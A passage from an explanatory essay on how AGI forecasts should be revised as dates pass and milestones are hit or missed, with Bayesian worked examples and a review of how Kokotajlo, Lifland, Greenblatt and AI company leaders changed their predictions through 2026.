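| 2026 | 70% | End of 2031 | 5.0 years |
| 2027 | 65% | Spring 2033 | 5.3 years |
| 2028 | 59% | Late summer 2034 | 5.7 years |
| 2029 | 50% | End of 2035 | 6.0 years |

If 2030 begins without AGI, 60% of the original probability is left, and half of that falls between 2030 and 2035. The median has therefore moved four years later, to 2035, though only three years have passed.

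The new median doesn't depend on how likely the fast scenario seemed beforehand. If Todd gave the fast scenario 65% and split the rest equally between the two later periods, his median at the start of 2027 would be spring 2029. At 15%, it would be late 2034. If 2030 arrived without AGI, both medians would move to the end of 2035, because the two later periods would still have equal weights. That is a shift of nearly seven years in the first case and about one in the second. A large revision after a date passes may therefore simply reflect how much probability the forecaster had put on the years before it.

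When a date passes without AGI, readers should also adjust how much they trust each forecaster, though usually not by much. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, one who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and one who gave it 10%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the reader should trust them in the ratio of 60 to 90, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 60% and 90%. The first forecaster's share of the reader's trust therefore falls from 50% to 40%, and the second's rises to 60%. In the discussion of Ord's essay for Forethought, one reader worried that if 2027 passed without the events of *AI 2027*, many people would write its authors off as always wrong. That would be a mistake if the authors had given that year a probability of, say, 20%, since they would also have given an 80% chance that the events would not happen then.

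### Milestones reached and missed

When a date passes without AGI, the years up to that date drop out of the forecast, and the remaining years keep the same odds relative to each other. A missed milestone can change those relative odds, because it is evidence about the speed of progress.

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that AI has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone during 2027 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If AI misses the milestone, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each kind of progress by the chance of a miss given that kind of progress, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for fast progress and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for slow progress. The probability of fast progress is now 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If AI reaches the milestone, the corresponding calculation gives 80%.

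What counts is the difference between the two expectations. The next table starts from an even chance of fast progress each time.

| Chance of reaching it if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Chance of fast progress after a miss | Chance of fast progress after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 2% | 48% | 83% |
| 98% | 90% | 17% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

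A milestone that was unlikely either way, as in the second row, provides strong evidence if AI reaches it and almost none if AI doesn't. If AI fails to cure a major disease in 2027, even people who expect AGI in 2029 have little reason to reconsider. An easy milestone provides strong evidence only if AI misses it, because success was expected. A failure on one of Cotra's harder tasks for 2026 should therefore count for less than a failure on one of her easier ones.

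To see how this changes a forecast date, suppose AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving of 13% if progress is fast and 3.4% if it is slow, which gives median waits of 5 and 20 years. In a year without AGI, the milestone in the first row has an 80% chance of being reached if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

| Situation | Chance of fast progress | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | Median date |
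|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50% | 49% | Spring 2036 |
| Start of 2028, no AGI, no milestone was due | 47% | 45% | Autumn 2037 |
| Start of 2028, no AGI, milestone reached | 78% | 58% | Spring 2034 |
| Start of 2028, no AGI, milestone missed | 18% | 32% | Mid-2043 |

A year without AGI, by itself, moves the median about 17 months later. If AI also misses the milestone, the median moves more than seven years later in total. If AI reaches the milestone, the median ends up two years earlier than it was at the start of 2027, even though AGI has not arrived. A forecaster can therefore rationally bring the date forward year after year without AGI appearing.

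Recording a milestone only as reached or missed by its deadline loses information about how late it was. OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents", meaning AI systems that carry out long series of tasks on their own. According to 80,000 Hours, many people were disappointed with progress at the end of that year and mocked the slogan. By early 2026, many software engineers thought coding agents were reliable enough to be extremely useful. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, said in October 2025 that agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

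A forecaster who marked agents as a miss on 31 December 2025 still needed to measure the delay, because its length helps show how far to move later dates. If a milestone expected after 12 months takes 15, progress has run at 80% of the expected speed. If that pace continues, an AGI date five years away slips by 15 months. A single delay is a poor measure of speed, so a forecaster should average over several milestones before moving a date this way.

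### Why AI missed the milestone

These calculations assume that a milestone was missed because the work was harder than expected. If companies had all the chips, money and freedom they expected and still fell short, the forecaster should doubt fast progress more and expect later milestones to be late too.

If researchers deliberately pause their work, the absence of AGI during the pause is not evidence of how hard it is to build. The forecaster should therefore move the probability assigned to those years to later years instead of removing it.

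Suppose AI companies stop all frontier work throughout 2028 and 2029, and the supply of chips stays the same. In January 2030 they would be where they were in January 2028. Todd's weights give a median wait of 5.3 years from that position, so the new median would be spring 2035. If the companies had worked through both years without reaching AGI, the median would be the end of 2035, because they would have used up two promising years. A real pause would probably fall somewhere in between, because some research would continue and factories might keep making chips.

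A recession or war that slows AI work has much the same effect as a pause. Forecasters who had assumed no major pause, such as the AI Futures Project, would then still have to say what date they now expect.

Finally, the milestone may have been badly chosen. It may measure something that matters little for AGI, as chess did, depend on a faulty test, or be so vague that nobody can agree whether AI has reached it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the milestone in the example was so badly chosen that AI had a 50% chance of reaching it whether progress was fast or slow. The chance of a miss is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29% under fast progress and 71% under slow progress. A miss now lowers the chance of fast progress from 50% to 29%, instead of to 20%, and a success raises it to 71%, instead of to 80%.

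Vagueness becomes a bigger problem as a milestone gets closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Climbers in the valley can see that they will have to pass through it, but once they are in the mist, they can't tell when they entered. A reader of the essay replied that people would also argue for years about whether AI had crossed Ord's own threshold, which is AI that could take over the world or double the pace of science. Ord agreed that this threshold was vague but preferred it to a precise one, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A forecast of when AI will reach that level could depend on the hardest 1% of jobs, perhaps ones that people keep for legal reasons, which matter little for the effects that Ord cares about. Forecasters may therefore have to choose between a milestone they can score and one that captures what matters.

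Before the date arrives, forecasters can write down what counts as success, how likely they think success is under fast and slow progress, and which outside events would excuse a failure. Otherwise, they may be tempted to judge whether the milestone was well chosen by whether it was met.

### Why nobody can expect their own probability to fall

Since milestones can move a forecast in either direction, one might hope to predict which way it will go. For a probability, this is impossible. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the principle: any chance of evidence that would raise a probability has to be balanced by a chance of evidence that would lower it. If H is "AGI arrives by the end of 2035" and E is some possible piece of news, then

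P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after learning whether E is true, and it equals the probability the forecaster holds today. A forecaster who expects that average to be lower than today's estimate should already have lowered the estimate.

The two sides can still differ in size. In the example with fast and slow progress, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 was 49% at the start of 2027. The forecaster sees three possible outcomes for the year:

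- AGI arrives (8.2%), and the probability rises to 100%
- AGI doesn't arrive but AI reaches the milestone (44.5%), and the probability rises to 58%
- AGI doesn't arrive and AI misses the milestone (47.3%), and the probability falls to 32%.

The average of 100%, 58% and 32%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is again 49%. If no milestone is due, the forecaster is 92% sure that the probability will fall, but only to 45%, and the 8% chance of a jump to 100% balances this. So a forecaster can correctly predict that the probability will most likely fall, but not that it will fall on average.

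The median date, however, moves later after every year in which AGI doesn't arrive and there is no other news. If 100 imagined worlds all start 2027 with the simplified version of Todd's weights, AGI will have arrived in 40 of them by January 2030. In the other 60, forecasters will have moved their median from the end of 2031 to the end of 2035, and lowered their chance of AGI by the end of 2035 from 70% to 50%. Averaged over all 100 worlds, that chance is still 70%, because it is now 100% in the 40 worlds that have AGI. But people in the other 60 see only that the forecast dates keep moving later.

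A record of slipping dates justifies correcting for future slippage in advance only if the dates have slipped by more than the passing of time can explain, or if AI has repeatedly missed milestones that the forecaster had thought likely. For example, someone at the start of 2027 might think the median will probably move to the end of 2035 by 2030. Adopting that date at once would ignore the 40 worlds in which AGI arrives before the median slips that far.

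Excuses made after the event also break the rule. If a forecaster counts every success as evidence of fast progress and blames every miss on a bad milestone, their probability of fast progress can only go up. They could predict this before seeing any results, so the results are not evidence.

### Testing for too much revision

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test of whether people change their minds too much. The test compares two quantities for someone who repeatedly gives a probability π for the same event. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. If the person updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps making large changes without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

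A forecaster who starts at 70% for "AGI by the end of 2035" has an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The sum of the squared changes in the estimate, called its movement, should therefore average about 0.21 by the time the question is settled. The simplified Todd forecast, which falls from 70% to 65%, 59% and 50% by January 2030, has a movement of only 0.014. A forecast that also starts at 70% and ends at 50%, but passes through 40%, 75% and 45%, has a movement of 0.305. Before the question is even settled, that is more than a correct forecaster should expect from start to finish.

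That alone proves little, since honest forecasters sometimes receive news that keeps changing direction. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single series that starts at 70% must have movement above about 2.5 before one can reject correct updating with 95% confidence. That would take about 27 swings of 30 percentage points each. The threshold is deliberately cautious, and the test becomes much more powerful with many questions and forecasters.

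An estimate that drifts steadily in one direction is even harder to fault. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, an observer gives him a 1 in 8 chance of winning. Each week without a gaffe doubles that chance, to 1 in 4, then 1 in 2, then certainty. Seen on their own, these rises might look biased because they all go in the same direction. In the same way, the chance that AGI will not arrive by 2035 rises with each year that passes without it, and that rise is not a sign of bias.

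Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found overreaction. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, however, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal after they removed very short-lived price changes.

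*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most AI news is weak evidence, such as a slightly better model or a benchmark result that many people had expected. If AI forecasters react the same way, they probably revise their dates too much from month to month and too little when something surprising happens.

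Nobody can run this test on published dates alone. A swing of 30 points in a probability is large for any question because probabilities run from 0 to 100%, but dates have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from correct updating if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. A median date isn't an expected value, but it has the same weakness. A shift of five years is large for someone who was sure of 2030 and small for someone whose forecast ran from 2028 to 2100. Showing that a forecaster has overreacted would require their probability for one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035 under one definition, recorded repeatedly over several years.

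## How forecasters changed their dates between 2018 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are among the few forecasters who have left a public record of how their AGI dates changed over several years. Both moved their median dates earlier by decades between 2018 and 2024, later by several years during 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

### Two forecasters' medians

The next two tables combine a history that AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with the group's later updates. When a forecaster gave only a year, the wait is counted to the middle of that year, as in Lifland's graph. The AGI medians for April 2026 are approximate, because the group announced only that both had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

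**Kokotajlo**

| Date of forecast | AGI median | Remaining wait (years) | Automated coder median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | | 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 | | 50% chance of the "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 | | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | | He had joined OpenAI |
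| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 | | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
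| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | Coding uplift, revenue and the pace of *AI 2027* |

**Lifland**

| Date of forecast | AGI median | Remaining wait (years) | Automated coder median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 | | He thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
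| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 | | Probably GPT-4; he no longer remembers exactly |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 | | Early results from the group's first model; high scores on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 | | The finished model, adjusted later for possible mistakes |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8.0 | | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
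| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 | | Early results from the group's second model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9.0 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.3 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | | | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue, adjusted later for unknown errors and shortages of data |

Kokotajlo's early figures are the least reliable. Years later, Lifland worked out the first two from single probabilities. The 20-year drop during 2020 came when Kokotajlo switched from forecasting HLMI to forecasting a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before machines can do every task, so the switch may explain some of the drop.

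From the end of 2022 until January 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027, while the time left until that date shrank from 4.5 years to 2.5. The group began writing *AI 2027* during this period. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

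His dates then slipped by about two and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026. The passing of time explains little of this. If in February he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving over those eleven months, and about 15% a year around his median, then eleven months without AGI would have moved his median to the old 55% point, only four months later. The rest of the slip came because he changed his mind about how fast AI was improving.

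Lifland's four changes between December 2024 and November 2025 are harder to interpret because they all came at least partly from the group's own models. In July 2025 he moved his date two years later, partly because the group had found mistakes in its calculations. AI progress had not slowed enough to justify the whole revision.

Over seven months in 2026, both men moved their median forecasts for an automated coder about two years earlier. The April change was partly a response to the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were repeating their early forecasts in private as well as in public.

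*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gave ranges around its August medians. Kokotajlo put a 90% chance on the automated coder arriving by April 2030. Lifland put the same chance on it arriving by October 2070, although his median was only about two years later than Kokotajlo's. If April 2030 passes without an automated coder, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the outcome will be one to which Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance and Lifland nearly 50%. A reader who had trusted them equally should then put about a sixth of their trust in Kokotajlo and the rest in Lifland.

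### The jump in November 2026

The group changed its forecasts again within three months. It estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that using AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and an even smaller chance in the other two versions.

In August, Kokotajlo had also given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. The midpoint of their 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, which would make the median wait for AGI a little over a year.

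To turn METR's finding into a date, the forecasters ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from a small set of runs that were very unlikely under the model. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect its later dates. The forecasters looked for the error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

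Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, thought people were changing their dates too quickly. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast late dates expect the hard part to come after that, when AI has to learn work that there is little data on, and nothing in METR's report suggests that this step will be easier than they think. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

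thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made almost the opposite complaint. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thought anyone who made a large change in November should have made it months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. Six weeks before, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If he is right, some of the November jump was a late reaction to old news.

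### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes many predictions for specific dates, including benchmark scores, computing power, revenue and how much AI speeds up research. Its authors compare these with what has happened and express actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 65%, a year of real progress takes AI about as far as eight months of the scenario. They put the pace at roughly 65% in April 2026 and 70–90% in August, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

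AI Futures Project gets a date by stretching the scenario's timeline to match the actual pace of progress. If a milestone comes m months after April 2025, when the scenario was published, and progress continues at a fraction r of the scenario's pace, the milestone arrives m/r months after publication. The group calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that m is about 20, and the other dates in this table use that value.

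| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months from April 2025 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | Early 2027 |
| 75% | 27 | Mid-2027 |
| 65% | 31 | Late 2027 |
| 60% | 33 | Early 2028 |
| 17% | 118 | Early 2035 |

The last row is there because the blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Someone who thinks the research speed-up matters most, and that it will keep lagging by as much, would expect the automated coder in the mid-2030s. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

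Second Thoughts put revenue at 80% of the prediction, but one of the graders replied that companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's. According to Todd, *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The rise from 65% to 70–90% partly reflects changes in the grading method. The second grading dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and estimated AI's speed-up separately for public and internal models. A single pace also can't represent a predicted event that doesn't happen. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power in mid-2026, but nothing like that had happened by August.

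In November the speed-up measure went from weakest to strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up METR had found was five months ahead of the scenario. Insiders already knew some of this, because METR's evidence included three Anthropic models that the company had not released. Anyone grading the scenario from public models alone would have missed them.

Kokotajlo gave the grading little weight. In August he moved his date for an automated coder only one month earlier because of it. Such a small change seems about right, because the grading method assumes a constant pace of progress, and the main disagreement is over whether that pace will change.

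### Greenblatt's change of mind, and Karpathy's

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were reasonably strong arguments that AI would improve extremely quickly that year. In his fast scenario, companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and get much larger training runs to work, and their models would reach a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by August.

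In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, but there had been no very large jump.

He moved his dates later in a year when AI improved faster than its historical trend. This makes sense because he had given some probability to much faster progress, which didn't happen. His probability of full automation by 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, as it would after seeing evidence about half as likely if full automation comes by then as if it doesn't.

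For automation to come early, he thought AI would probably have to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which he considered about 25% likely. That would require time horizons to double every 96 days on average, and he expected them to double every 170 days. He thought fully automating research engineering might then take another two years, and automating the rest of AI research a further 3 to 18 months.

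By April 2026 Greenblatt seems to have changed direction, towards earlier dates. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's update that month, a forecaster who appears from the replies to be him gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and a 25% chance by mid-2028. That median was about two years earlier than Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast implied. The forecaster soon added that he had moved to slightly later dates after thinking more carefully, and that his views were not very stable.

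Another reader noticed that the latest trend had AI managing month-long tasks only about six months earlier than before. The forecaster replied that he also expected more acceleration from AI itself, and that time horizons would start growing faster than exponentially sooner than he had thought. Most of the two-year change therefore came from his expectations about what would happen beyond the measurable part of the trend.

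These probabilities concern one fixed event, so Augenblick and Rabin's test applies. A forecast that starts at 25% has an uncertainty of 0.19. Going down to 15% and back to slightly over 25% gives a movement of a little more than 0.02. That is far too little to suggest that Greenblatt overreacts to news, even though he reversed direction within eight months. Later evidence also went further than he expected. According to thezvi, he had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

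Karpathy's change of view was quicker and narrower. In October 2025 he expected agents to need another decade, but by December newer coding agents had made him feel left behind as a programmer. His October forecast was about agents that could do an employee's work in general, while the newer agents impressed him by how well they wrote code. He could have kept his late date for AGI without contradicting himself, but his surprise about coding gave him reason to be less confident about the other abilities he thought were ten years away.

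### Deadlines set by company leaders

Forecasts by the heads of AI companies attract more attention and usually give less detail. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and said at Davos in January 2026 that it would arrive "by year-end" if xAI could expand its infrastructure. The article gives the wrong median for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so its other details may also be unreliable. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

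Musk's first prediction was wrong. With a few weeks of 2026 left, his second could come true only with an AI that no forecaster in the AI Futures Project thinks exists. He also made it conditional on infrastructure without saying how much xAI would have to build, so he has an excuse if it fails.

Anthropic has made the most detailed prediction. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, work alone for weeks and use a computer as well as the most capable people. Companies could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

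In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make this precise enough to fail. He took it to mean that AI could do, with virtually no human help, all of the following:

- AI research, at least as fast as people would do it
- the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company, in most fields
- the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though not all of them at once.

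He would call the prediction clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of any of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt wrote some for it in late 2025. He did this by compressing the remaining events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
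|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI as Anthropic describes it |

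In December 2026, Anthropic appears to be behind this schedule. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers still controlled the work and mostly used AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The 12-fold speed-up from the informal staff votes would be well ahead of the September figure. But if Anthropic's engineers really worked 12 times as fast, the company would probably be improving its models by more than a factor of two.

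Greenblatt's expectations were too low. He thought research engineers might work about twice as fast by early 2027, but METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled in speed. Doubling overall progress is a much larger effect than doubling engineers' speed, because faster engineers still have to wait for chips and experiments. He had also written that the existing trend would bring the 80% time horizon to three hours by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos preview reached three hours in the spring.

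Nobody can score Anthropic's prediction yet because the deadline is months away. In some of the AI Futures Project's November calculations, AI takes over AI research before July 2027. The prediction could still come true for research but not for white-collar jobs.

Anthropic never said how likely it considered powerful AI to be, but Greenblatt assumed about 50%. If so, a reader who trusts Anthropic and Greenblatt equally should lower Anthropic's share of that trust from 50% to 35% after a miss and raise it to 89% after a success. A miss would embarrass the company but would be only moderate evidence against its judgement.

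Todd's review of recent forecasts found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If powerful AI also took one to three times as long as the nearly two years Anthropic forecast, it would arrive between early 2027 and the end of 2030. This correction is rough, because delays may not grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

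In September 2026, the debate briefly shifted from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When the test was released in March, the best AI score was 0.5%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores on the day of the release. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory of the task. ARC Prize said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

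The higher score is a fair measure of what Astra can do with good supporting software, which is how customers will use it. But even a perfect score would not prove that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles are a small part of cognitive work. People can still reasonably treat failure on a test that anyone can pass as evidence against AGI. OpenAI's plans also count against the claim. The company is still working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a strange target if it already had AI as good as top experts at everything.

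Marcus's judgement has no special authority here. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make the kind of progress in mathematics it has since made, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

People can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had promised stronger precautions once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's later estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range extending well above and below it. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

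### How a changed definition hides a miss or a hit

This could happen with Anthropic's prediction. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes both proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same newsletter called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

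If AI is still in this position in July 2027, Anthropic could hide a failed prediction by saying it had mainly meant science, and a critic could deny a partial success by treating the novels as essential and the mathematics as a trick. Greenblatt's criteria make both harder, but they only establish when the prediction has clearly failed. A system that can do AI research but not office work would be neither a clear failure nor what Anthropic described.

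Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 had a different fault, which is that a company could meet that target without being much closer to AGI. Greenblatt thought the prediction hadn't come true, but also that it would have meant little if it had. Anthropic's staff were reporting a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

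People who decline to count an achievement as AGI are not always moving the goalposts, because they may have said beforehand that it wouldn't count. In *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, an online discussion that appears to date from about 2022, one person predicted that AI would be able to solve all the Millennium Prize Problems without being AGI. That person can consistently deny that the recent proofs amount to AGI. Another participant insisted that GPT-3 had been AGI all along, because a system can be general without matching people. By that definition, AGI already existed when Kokotajlo and Lifland made the forecasts in the two tables that date from after early 2020.

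### Is AGI always the same distance away?

If forecasters always expected the same wait for AGI, their dates would move one year later each year. The waits in the first two tables fit this pattern over some periods and not at all over others.

| Forecaster and period | Time passed | Change in the median date | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 to January 2025 | 3.4 years | 2 years earlier | 7.9 to 2.5 years |
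| Kokotajlo, December 2022 to January 2026 | 3.1 years | 3.5 years later | 4.5 to 4.9 years |
| Lifland, 2021 to April 2025 | 3.8 years | 29 years earlier | 39 to 6.2 years |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 0.8 years | 3.5 years later | 6.2 to 9.0 years |

The charge that AGI always stays the same number of years away is fair for Kokotajlo between the end of 2022 and January 2026, when three years passed and AGI was no closer by his own estimate. It is wrong for his record as a whole, and for Lifland's. Lifland's expected wait grew during 2025, but it fell overall from 39 years in 2021 to about seven by April 2026. The charge fits Musk best, since he changed his forecast from 2025 to 2026.

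Several people in the 2022 discussion had moved their dates later. One had founded a company in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, then closed it after a couple of years because he or she had decided that AGI was much further away. Another had lost confidence because self-driving cars were so slow to arrive. Forecasters who give up on early dates may stop publishing them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland can't be taken to represent everyone who expected AGI soon.

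A third person had predicted in 2015 that AGI would arrive in about ten years and had since moved their median to around 2030. They joked at their own expense that, if the pattern continued, they would move it to 2032.5 in 2029 and to 2033.75 in 2032. Each change is half the size of the one before, so the dates would approach 2035 without passing it. The wait would shrink from about ten years to less than two, even though the median moved later each time.
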